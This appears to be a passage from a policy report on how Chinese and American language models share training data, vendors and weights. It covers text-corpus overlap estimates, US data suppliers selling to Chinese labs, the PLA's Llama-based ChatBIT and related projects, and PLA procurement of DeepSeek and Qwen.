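How much of a large Chinese corpus also appears in a large American one, as the same page or a near-copy? No published figure answers this, but a simple calculation gives a sense of the possible range. Take two corpora of 15 trillion tokens each, about the size of those behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and make three assumptions:

- Half of the Chinese developer's text is English or code from public sources. DeepSeek-V2's stated ratio works out at about 47 per cent English if other languages are ignored.
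- The American developer has 60 per cent of that half.
- The two have none of the remaining text in common. This is slightly too low, but Meta reported that only 0.13 per cent of Llama 2's corpus was identifiably Chinese.

The overlap is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent of the Chinese corpus, which is 4.5 trillion tokens.

The 60 per cent is a guess. One reason to think the share is fairly high is that good English web text is scarce compared with the size of modern corpora. Removing near-copies across all of FineWeb's crawls at once left only about 4 trillion tokens. Two developers who each want several trillion will end up with many of the same pages, however they filter them. If the American developer had only 30 per cent of the Chinese developer's public English text and code, the answer would fall to 15 per cent. If it had 90 per cent, the answer would rise to 45 per cent.

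The undisclosed text matters more. If a share u of the Chinese corpus comes from undisclosed sources, and the American developer has a fraction x of that text, the total overlap is (1 − u) × 30 per cent + u × x, where 30 per cent is the overlap in the disclosed part. x would be near zero if the undisclosed text were private chat logs or text written by a company's own models, but might be 80 per cent if it were unnamed book collections and crawls of the same popular sites.

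| Undisclosed share of the corpus | Overlap if none of it is common | Overlap if 80 per cent of it is common |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 23 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 15 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 8 per cent | 68 per cent |

The DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 papers name almost no sources, so the origin of nearly all the models' training data is undisclosed. The overlap could be a tenth or two thirds and still be consistent with the public record. It seems safe to say little more than that both sides trained on trillions of the same tokens.

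The overlap in training text is also lopsided. Nearly half of DeepSeek-V2's training text was English, whereas Llama 2's included almost no Chinese, and multilingual text of all kinds made up 8 per cent of Llama 3's. Chinese models' training data therefore probably includes a large part of the material about the United States used to train American models, while American models' training data includes much less of what Chinese people write for each other.

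### Companies that sell data to both countries

Large laboratories scraped most of the web long ago, and ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* gives datasets written by human experts as one large reason their models have kept improving. Mercor, based in San Francisco, is among the biggest suppliers. It pays lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to assess models' answers. Its main customers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Surge AI, Turing and AfterQuery are American competitors.

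Some of these companies also sell reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a software project with bugs to fix. A model attempts tasks in the environment and receives a score, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Environments influence how a model goes about a job, whereas web pages mostly supply its general knowledge.

On 5 August 2026 Forbes reported that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traced the figure to two entrepreneurs in the data business, who heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate is therefore second-hand, and the people who passed it on may gain from making the market look large. It covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for environments.

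The published figures for individual companies account for less than a fifth of the $500 million. Chinese laboratories provided about 2 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter. Revenue that quarter was probably $300 million to $500 million, so the Chinese share would be $6 million to $10 million, or up to $40 million over a year. AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Surge, Turing and smaller companies could account for the rest, but no public figures confirm this.

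In November, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarised a ChinaTalk investigation that connected nine companies with work for Chinese laboratories: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. ChinaTalk cautioned that the work and the strength of the evidence varied by company. Its most specific finding was that Mercor had apparently sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier seen messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee had bought something, but the messages did not show what.

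A guide that Mercor published on 1 September gives some idea of how much such material can improve a model. Mercor trained a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 on 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent. Mercor has an obvious interest in a good result, and the guide does not link the work to any purchase by Alibaba, so it could have been simply a demonstration. The research firm SemiAnalysis said it believed that Surge's environments had played a major role in improving two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Its opinion is informed, but no proof has been published.

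King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, a New York Post report, named Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing and noted that none had responded to requests for comment. At the end of August, Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that a company wanting federal contracts should not help "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI". The Pentagon listed Tencent as such a company in January 2025, but the listing does not by itself forbid Americans from selling it training data.

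The connection to the American government is real but limited. According to *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 that drew on the Post and Forbes, Surge has had small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July. These contracts show that the same companies serve both kinds of customer, but not that the Pentagon and a Chinese laboratory received the same data. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed McCaul's demand to American anxiety and stressed the 2 per cent figure.

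A November 2026 report by two House committees, the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the Homeland Security Committee, concludes, in its third finding, that American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC models". The committees name three companies that gave them documents and briefings: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three use AI models, and none is in the business of selling training data. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, so they may know more than they can publish.

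*Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), written on behalf of Scale AI, another large supplier, notes that the committees recommended that Congress examine the sales. Scale says that it has a long-standing policy of not selling data to Chinese laboratories or training models for them, and that it has turned down revenue as a result. It competes with Mercor for defence customers and would benefit if Congress made its policy a rule. According to the Russian business reporter Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, the founders of Scale and Micro1, a third supplier, had already criticised Mercor's Chinese business, and Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who know of Mercor's plans to open an Asian office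 in 2027, partly to win more Chinese clients.

Data suppliers probably sometimes sell the same material to more than one buyer. Forbes described standard datasets that a company can offer to several buyers, and ChinaTalk said that suppliers may adapt or reuse environments. A Chinese and an American model trained on the same standard dataset would share a small but specific origin. If the supplier wrote separate data for each client, the models would share only the supplier's methods and perhaps the work of some of the same experts.

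Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest data suppliers, also increasingly works for Chinese developers, Palazzolo reported for The Information. China is building its own data industry as well. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 硅星人Pro, described talks in which UniPat, a company less than a year old, sought about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, reportedly with money from Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba and ByteDance run the platforms Siriser and Xpert, which pay Chinese teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan a task, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). If these efforts succeed, Chinese laboratories will need fewer American datasets regardless of what Congress decides.

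### From shared text to shared judgement

Chinese regulation makes the web text used in the two countries less alike. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard of February 2024 tells developers to reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. Its list of 31 risks starts with incitement to subvert state power. Inspectors must also check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the finished corpus, and at least 96 per cent must pass. The 2023 rules exempt organisations, presumably including the PLA, that do not offer their models to the public. But if a military system is built on a commercial Chinese model, that model has already been trained on the text its developer kept.

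The choice of training text can change what a model learns about politics even when the training method stays the same. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained one simple language program on the Chinese-language Wikipedia and another on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship. The programs represented each word according to the words that appeared near it. The Wikipedia program placed "democracy" closer to words such as "stability", while the Baidu Baike program placed it closer to words such as "chaos". Modern models are far more complex, and later training can override such associations, so the experiment is better evidence about the text than about today's chatbots.

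DeepSeek removed what it called contentious content, including values shaped by particular regional cultures, from the training data for DeepSeek-V2. It reported that this filtering made the model do worse than its competitors on a set of moral questions in a standard American exam. DeepSeek asked three educated people to answer 420 of the questions independently, and they agreed poorly with each other and with the official answers. The company concluded that the exam reflected American values. Whether or not that conclusion is fair, the model differed from its rivals on questions of judgement even though it had trained on a great deal of English text.

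Model-written text makes it harder to compare the two countries' training data. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3. This text would not match an American corpus word for word, but it can repeat facts and mistakes that the earlier models learned from the web. Training a Chinese model on an American model's output creates a closer link than any web page they share. Private and military documents differ between the two sides, but developers usually add them only after training the base model on the public web.

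Shared web text is the widest overlap between American and Chinese systems, because almost every large model learned from it. For the same reason, it is the weakest evidence that two particular systems will reach similar judgments. DeepSeek and Llama have it in common much as Llama and GPT do, so it cannot explain why one pair of models should agree more than another. It is a better guide to common factual errors, such as the harbour depth in the Norvia and Meridia example. American and Chinese assistants' assessments of a blockade of Taiwan would depend much more on Chinese-language sources, fine-tuning and secret files, very little of which the two sides share.

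## ChatBIT and other Chinese military work on Meta's Llama

Models that share weights are more closely related than models that share only web text. The best-documented military example of shared weights is ChatBIT, a chatbot that Chinese researchers made in 2024 from Meta's first LLaMA model. The researchers named the base model and had no obvious reason to falsely claim an American one, so its origin is fairly certain. It is much less clear how well ChatBIT worked, and there is no public evidence that the PLA ever put it into service.

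### What the researchers built

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) described ChatBIT in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, a seven-page article in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defence Technology. Three of the six researchers, including the lead author Zhang Huaping, worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials probably explain the chatbot's name. A fourth was at Minzu University of China, and the other two were at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Their only listed grant came from Beijing's municipal science foundation, which suggests a fairly ordinary academic project.

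ChatBIT was designed for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as news reports and websites. Zhang and colleagues thought that existing models invented too many facts for this work. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion weights. They compared ChatBIT with only one other model, Vicuna-13B.

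Like ChatBIT, Vicuna was built on LLaMA. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), its developers fine-tuned LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The experiment therefore compared two sets of fine-tuning data on the same base model. It did not compare ChatBIT with GPT-4 or any Chinese model.

Zhang and colleagues scored the answers with BLEU and three versions of ROUGE, which count the words a model's answer shares with a reference answer, so a high score does not mean the answer is right. Suppose the reference is "The missile can reach targets 300 kilometres away." One model wrongly answers, "The missile can reach targets 900 kilometres away." Another correctly answers, "Its range is about 300 kilometres." The table gives the scores for both, out of 100, beside ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna.

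| Measure | What it counts | Wrong answer | Correct answer | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Runs of one to four words in the answer that also occur in the reference | 59 | 0 | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words of the reference that recur in the answer | 88 | 25 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words that recur | 71 | 14 | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words in the same order, with gaps allowed | 88 | 25 | 1.59 |

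The wrong answer's BLEU score combines the shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that match the reference: (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5)^(1/4) = 0.59. The correct answer scores zero because it shares no three-word run with the reference.

ChatBIT's leads are small and may not mean that its answers are more accurate. Fine-tuning on 100,000 military dialogues trains a model to imitate the usual wording of such answers. If the test questions resembled those dialogues, ChatBIT would match more words in the reference answers than Vicuna even if it were no more accurate. Word overlap therefore cannot establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information. This measure is even less useful for questions of military judgement, such as whether an exercise is cover for an attack, because those seldom have an agreed reference answer.

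*PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) retells two examples from the ChatBIT paper. ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese method for rating what a weapon adds to combat power. The researchers chose both examples, and both test recall. Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, concluded that ChatBIT appeared powerful. That seems too generous for a small model that narrowly beat one other Llama-based model.

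### Two errors in the coverage

Most people learned of ChatBIT from a Reuters report on 1 November 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Pomfret and Pang wrote that the researchers had used Llama 2 13B and that Meta had released it in February 2023. But Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023) gives Llama 2's release date as 18 July 2023, and the model Meta released that February was the first LLaMA.

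The researchers' abstract names LLaMA-13B. So does Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future. Cheung writes that the model is based on Llama 2 but describes the first LLaMA, which Meta introduced in early 2023 and trained on one trillion tokens. The same mistake appears in RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies.

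The version matters because Meta pretrained the two models separately, so a flaw specific to Llama 2's weights may not exist in ChatBIT. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) likens ChatBIT to Defense Llama, an American military assistant, because both come from Meta's Llama family. But Scale AI built Defense Llama on Llama 3, which Meta also pretrained separately. The two assistants' base models share a developer and a good deal of web text, but not weights.

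The other error concerns a figure of 90 per cent. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, which could easily lead a reader to think that ChatBIT was nearly as good as GPT-4. The figure comes from Vicuna's developers, who said that their model had reached more than 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, not of GPT-4, which they used as the judge. The title of their announcement mentions both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which may have caused the confusion. They also called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and asked for more rigorous tests.

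### How much of ChatBIT came from Meta

Nearly all the text behind ChatBIT was Meta's choice. If each of the 100,000 records had 500 tokens, the researchers added 50 million tokens to the one trillion that LLaMA-13B had already learned from. That is 0.005 per cent, or one token in 20,000. The record length is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend on it much:

| Assumed length of a record | Tokens added | Share of the pretraining text |
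|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 20 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 500 tokens | 50 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2,000 tokens | 200 million | 1 in 5,000 |

Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, made the same comparison to Reuters, calling the records "a drop in the ocean" and questioning what the researchers had achieved. Meta had an interest in playing the project down, but so few records could have added little to the model's knowledge. They could still have changed its behaviour, because even a little fine-tuning can substantially alter a model's tone, format and willingness to answer. Vicuna's developers turned the same base model into a fluent chatbot for about $300.

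The base model had also learned from very little Chinese text, a weakness in a Chinese military tool. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers complained about this and about the lack of military detail in Llama's training text. ChatBIT must have learned much of its Chinese military vocabulary from the fine-tuning records, while its background knowledge came mainly from English-language pages. Some of those pages probably came from American military websites, since Meta's corpus included C4.

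ChatBIT's base model also had no data on events after February 2023, when Meta released it. That is a serious limit in intelligence work unless an analyst supplies current documents. Haver summarises an August 2024 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, that made this point about large models in general. The article compared them to encyclopedias, which cannot replace up-to-date intelligence.

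### What low-rank adaptation changes

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights slightly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Cheung, citing the ChatBIT paper, describes LoRA as a crucial technique for customising Llama.

Each attention table in LLaMA-13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million weights. The model multiplies one such table, W, by a list of numbers, x, to get Wx. A developer using LoRA freezes W, adds two thin tables, A and B, and trains only those. The model then calculates Wx + BAx. If A has 8 rows and 5,120 columns, it reduces the input to eight numbers, and B, with 5,120 rows and 8 columns, expands them back to the original length.

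The two thin tables have 2 × 8 × 5,120 = 81,920 weights, about 0.3 per cent of the number in the table they modify. A developer who did this for two tables in each of LLaMA-13B's 40 layers would train about 6.6 million weights, equivalent to 0.05 per cent of the model. Eight is a common choice for the narrow dimension. A larger number would allow more complicated changes but add more weights to train.

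Such an addition can teach a model to use military terms, follow a report format or favour certain answers, and it can add some facts. But the frozen weights still determine most of the model's behaviour, so it keeps most of the base model's knowledge and blind spots, and quite possibly its weaknesses to adversarial prompts. Developers can add BA to W afterwards and distribute a single file, which hides the addition from a casual user. Anyone with the original LLaMA file could still subtract one set of weights from the other and find that most tables of weights had not changed.

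Full fine-tuning would not have hidden ChatBIT's parent model either. The weight tests described earlier identified the parent of a model that had been further trained on about 15,000 times the 50 million tokens assumed here for ChatBIT. An outsider would need ChatBIT's weights to run such a test.

### Radar jamming, simulated forces and police work

ChatBIT was one of several Chinese military projects that used Llama. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned defence conglomerate, used Llama 2 to help train a program for radar jamming, in which an aircraft transmits signals to stop an enemy radar from tracking it. According to Cheung, Llama 2 chose the broad settings for the jamming, and a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, made rapid adjustments as the enemy manoeuvred. A language model would probably be too slow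 to react to a radar in real time.

In one simulation, the combined system raised the agent's reward by about 25 to 31 per cent. The reward is a score defined by the designers, so this increase does not mean that 25 to 31 per cent more aircraft would survive. For example, if the designers gave 10 points for each broken radar lock and deducted 1 point for each wasted transmission, a rise from 40 to 51 points could come from eleven fewer wasted transmissions, with no more broken locks. Cheung reports that the agent both jammed more successfully and wasted fewer actions, but only in simulation, and a real radar crew might respond in ways that the simulation left out.

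At an August 2024 conference, researchers from an institute of the arms manufacturer NORINCO proposed using models such as Llama 2 for computer-generated forces, the simulated units that soldiers face in training exercises. The model would interpret the terrain and enemy movements, choose a course of action and supply scripts for the units' behaviour. Cheung reproduces the group's diagram of a training loop for Llama 2 70B but gives no performance figures. If the PLA ever adopts the idea, Chinese officers could practise against a simulated American force whose decisions came partly from an American company's model.

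Chinese police researchers similarly hoped to use Llama to extract details from reports and to summarise and classify incidents, drawing on crime records, social media posts and surveillance transcripts. The evidence of actual use is inconsistent. Pomfret and Pang describe a June 2024 paper on how Llama "had been used" for policing, and one of Cheung's headings refers to models "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare. But under that heading, Cheung writes only that researchers were studying the techniques, for instance in the city of Yueqing.

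Haver found three more patent applications that mention Llama, filed by PLA institutions in late 2024. Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, led the one filed in December.

| Organisation | Date | Llama version | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT's researchers | June 2024 | LLaMA-13B | Answering questions for open-source intelligence | Research paper |
| NORINCO institute | August 2024 | Llama 2 70B | Controlling simulated forces | Conference paper |
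| Academy of Military Science, Systems Engineering Institute | September 2024 | Llama and Llama 2, among others | Summarising intelligence | Patent application |
| AVIC | October 2024 | Llama 2 | Radar jamming | Research paper with a simulation |
| National University of Defence Technology | October 2024 | Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B | Processing satellite images | Patent application |
| Academy of Military Science, Military Science Information Research Center | December 2024 | Llama, among others | Writing Chinese briefs from English websites | Patent application |

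The patents are weaker evidence of lineage than the papers. Applicants often broaden their claims by listing every model that might work, and the December application names Alibaba's Qwen and three other model families alongside Llama. The satellite application is more specific, repeatedly referring to two small Llama models.

### A ban that Meta could not enforce

Meta had prohibited all of this military work. Its *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covered the first LLaMA, barred anyone from using or modifying the model for military purposes or for surveillance, including surveillance research. Building ChatBIT therefore broke the terms even if nobody used it outside the laboratory. Meta's later policy also banned military, warfare and espionage uses, and Meta kept the ban for Llama 4 in 2025. Meta treats anyone who uses the weights as bound by the agreement, whether or not they clicked a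 button to accept it.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was unauthorised. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model*, Meta also argued that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

The statement is partly right. LLaMA-13B was outdated, since Meta had released Llama 3.1 that July and Llama 3.2 in September. The researchers could also have managed without Meta, as a Chinese contractor, DataExa, was already using ChatGLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu and Tsinghua University, for a military intelligence chatbot in November 2023. But Meta was wrong that only a single version was involved, because AVIC and NORINCO had worked with Llama 2. And almost any model will be outdated by the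 time outsiders read a paper about it. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) puts the usual delay for Chinese military journals at one to two years.

The ban had little force against the PLA. Pomfret and Pang note that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms once the weights were public. To sue, Meta would have to learn of the use, obtain evidence from a military network, and find a court that could make the PLA comply. Cheung called the restrictions "paper tigers" and asked for stronger oversight, though it is hard to see what oversight could achieve after the weights are released. William Hannas, the lead analyst at CSET, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar".

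Meta's ban on military use gave American defence contractors that follow licences a reason to avoid Llama until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for the United States and its closest intelligence allies. Before then, the ban probably restrained the American military more than the Chinese one.

### Whether the PLA uses Llama

No Llama-based system is publicly known to be in service with the PLA. ChatBIT's researchers did not say whether anyone had adopted it, Reuters could not confirm its capabilities, and China's defence ministry did not reply to questions. The researchers wrote that they planned to explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Later accounts have blurred the distinction between planned and actual use. *Sovereign Large Language Models* describes ChatBIT as already in use for open-source intelligence, which the evidence does not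 support.

DataExa's Tianji, which the company markets as China's first military large model, is the closest of these systems to a product. DataExa has reportedly supplied several parts of the PLA. In October 2023 it said it had developed Tianji on a platform containing Llama, ChatGLM and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project. Llama's presence on the platform doesn't show that Tianji contains Llama's weights. Haver found that the intelligence chatbot in the company's video ran on ChatGLM, and a DataExa patent application from September 2024 uses Qwen as its base model.

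It is also unclear whether PLA researchers still build on Llama. The latest dated example in these sources is the December 2024 patent application. McFaul and Bresnick report that the PLA has since sought models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a congressional report that adds Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax. NORINCO seems to have turned towards Chinese models even earlier. Two months after its researchers presented their work on Llama 2, another of its institutes applied for a patent on an intelligence model based on ChatGLM.

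In a 2026 article, Cheung reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and names no new military system built on Llama's weights. This is only weak evidence that the work has stopped, because Cheung was looking for distillation and papers published in 2026 may describe experiments from 2024. Most likely, Llama was a convenient base while good Chinese models were scarce, and PLA researchers had less reason to choose it once they could download stronger models that already worked well in Chinese.

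A Chinese base model could still bring Llama into a military system indirectly. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, reports that many Chinese laboratories at first built on Llama and its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and calculations). A laboratory that started from Meta's weights passed them on to every later user, but one that copied only the architecture and pretrained from random weights did not. If the Chinese model is open-weight, an outsider can tell which the laboratory did by comparing the model's weights with Llama's.

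## Chinese military purchases of DeepSeek, Qwen and other domestic models

PLA buyers who name a language model in their public notices now usually name a Chinese one, most often DeepSeek's. The main Chinese developers report that they pretrained their large models themselves, so a unit that replaces Llama with one of these no longer uses an American company's weights. However, two of the smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 are Meta's Llama with further training, and a PLA laboratory seems to have asked for the larger of the two in May 2025.

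### How many notices name DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Over six months, dozens of documents on the PLA's procurement platform explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, according to Cheung and Lau's Jamestown Foundation article *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025).

The platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months. If "dozens" means 60, DeepSeek appeared in one notice in 75,000. AI purchases alone are a fairer comparison, because the platform covers far more than AI. Probasco and colleagues collected 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, or about 2,250 every six months, and 60 would be a little under 3 per cent of that. The comparison is loose because the years differ and the 9,000 include robots, autonomous vehicles and data systems.

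Reuters found fewer tenders than Jamestown did. Its reporters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, and saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. They could not verify all the tenders Jamestown cited. Jamestown had given Reuters its findings before publication, so the two counts are not fully independent.

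*The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026) overstates the number of DeepSeek tenders Jamestown examined, putting it in the hundreds. That figure probably comes from Cheung's analysis, which covered several hundred PLA tenders in all.

These are all counts of documents, and one purchase can produce several, such as a notice of intent to buy, a call for bids and an announcement of the winner. The counts also don't measure DeepSeek's share of the market, because Cheung and Lau were looking specifically for DeepSeek. The only direct comparison with Qwen is the twelve-to-one ratio in the Reuters sample, which is small and comes from the year DeepSeek became famous.

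McFaul and Bresnick have the largest collection, with thousands of AI-related documents from three years. It includes requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek, but they have not published a count for each model. In April 2026 they said their full study of language-model purchases was forthcoming.

### What the buyers want

The table lists the requests with known dates. McFaul and Bresnick describe the three from 2025. The others come from the November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, as summarised by IANS in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

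| Date | What the PLA asked for | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network, which staff could adapt locally | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A cyber range (a closed network for practising attack and defence) in Anhui Province | DeepSeek "and other large models" |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B |
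| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, question answering, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network with no internet connection | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Writing and checking medical records, and help with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
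| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range | DeepSeek |

The two cyber-range notices may concern the same project. Both list "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" as requirements. A buyer may have reissued an unsuccessful tender, or a second unit may have copied the first one's wording. Adding the House committees' examples to McFaul and Bresnick's could therefore count one range twice.

Much of this is ordinary staff work, which language models do fairly well, but other requests are more ambitious. McFaul and Bresnick describe one for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and another for a DeepSeek model to work with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from the internet, apparently to help the PLA influence particular people or groups.

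A notice that names DeepSeek may describe only part of the finished system. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 process only text, so the supplier of the August 2025 system would need something else to compare images. That could be one of DeepSeek's smaller image models or another company's model, and its lineage might be entirely different.

The same caution applies to advertised performance. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The system would have needed to assess about 208 scenarios a second, which is implausibly fast for a large language model reading and judging each one. More likely, a conventional simulation did most of the calculation and DeepSeek's model helped to set it up or explain the results.

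### The companies that won contracts

Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. In its study of contract awards across military AI, CSET concluded that state-owned enterprises still led, though newer private suppliers had a substantial role. Both findings could be right, because a small computer company can install a free model on a server much more easily than it can build a radar.

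Sun cites the CSET study's finding that nearly three-quarters of 338 winning suppliers reported no state ownership. The figure covers only suppliers with at least two awards, not all 1,560 winners.

Cheung and Lau list five private companies that won contracts. Shanghai Longjing Technology was to supply an "all-in-one system", which normally means a server with a model already installed. Zhejiang Hengda Network Engineering was to supply a server and install Chinese-made models for particular industries. Hubei Zhongke Network Technology and Shenzhen Xunfang Technology were to provide servers, and Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology was to provide computing power.

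Most of these purchases are for hardware, so they are poor evidence of lineage. The award identifies the company that sold the server, but a server bought to run DeepSeek can run Qwen, GLM or Llama just as well, and its operators can change the model in an afternoon without publishing a notice.

The case of 100 Trust also shows that winning a contract is weak evidence of quality. The company has 266 people and is based in a coal-mining region. It had clearance for classified projects, won one of the largest PLA contracts connected with DeepSeek, and builds its systems mainly on Huawei chips. According to Sun, the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force announced in February 2026 that 100 Trust had submitted falsified bidding materials, and banned it from all military procurement for a year. Sun does not identify the bid, so it may have had nothing to do with DeepSeek. Still,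 a buyer that had relied on the company's paperwork would have good reason to check what it had received.

### Doubts inside the PLA

PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Its supporters include authors at the National University of Defence Technology and at the Chengdu Aircraft Design Research Institute, part of AVIC. They like that it needs little computing power, which would let units run it on Chinese chips and keep using it when an enemy jams their communications.

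Some of the technical claims look doubtful. One paper from the university, as Cheung and Lau summarise it, claims that DeepSeek's design takes about 40 per cent less energy to train than systems of GPT-4's class. Another puts DeepSeek's model at about one-eighth of GPT-4's size, small enough for drones. OpenAI has published neither GPT-4's training energy nor its size, so both comparisons must rest on estimates. Even at one byte each, R1's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes, far too much for a small drone's computer.

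Researchers at the PLA Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy recognise that R1 is too big for small autonomous platforms. According to Cheung and Lau, the researchers consider the "more compact" V3 better suited, although it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. But V3 and R1 both have 671 billion weights, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base version further. Perhaps the researchers meant one of the small models released with R1, in which case the model's weights came from Alibaba or Meta.

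Other defence institutes complained of varying response times, results they could not reproduce when the network was under stress, and tests with too few examples to support firm conclusions. These are problems with the evaluations as much as with DeepSeek, but they suggest the PLA's own evidence was limited in mid-2025. Supporters of DeepSeek at the same institutions typically said its advantages still had to be confirmed in military testing.

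Some PLA authors also warn that open models could expose code, leak data or let an adversary manipulate the system. The ministries of Norvia and Meridia risked such manipulation when they downloaded the same base model.

A model fine-tuned on secret files might repeat them to someone without clearance, even on an isolated network. Haver reports that in 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science listed the difficulty of training on state secrets among the obstacles to using models for intelligence.

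In a patent application described by Haver, NORINCO proposes an intelligence model based on ChatGLM. The company would collect public reports, accounts from human sources, intercepted signals, maps and technical data, and turn them into nine datasets. Military specialists would check the examples used for fine-tuning. This would add some of China's most secret documents to a public base model. The application does not show that anyone assembled the datasets.

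### Which models contain American weights

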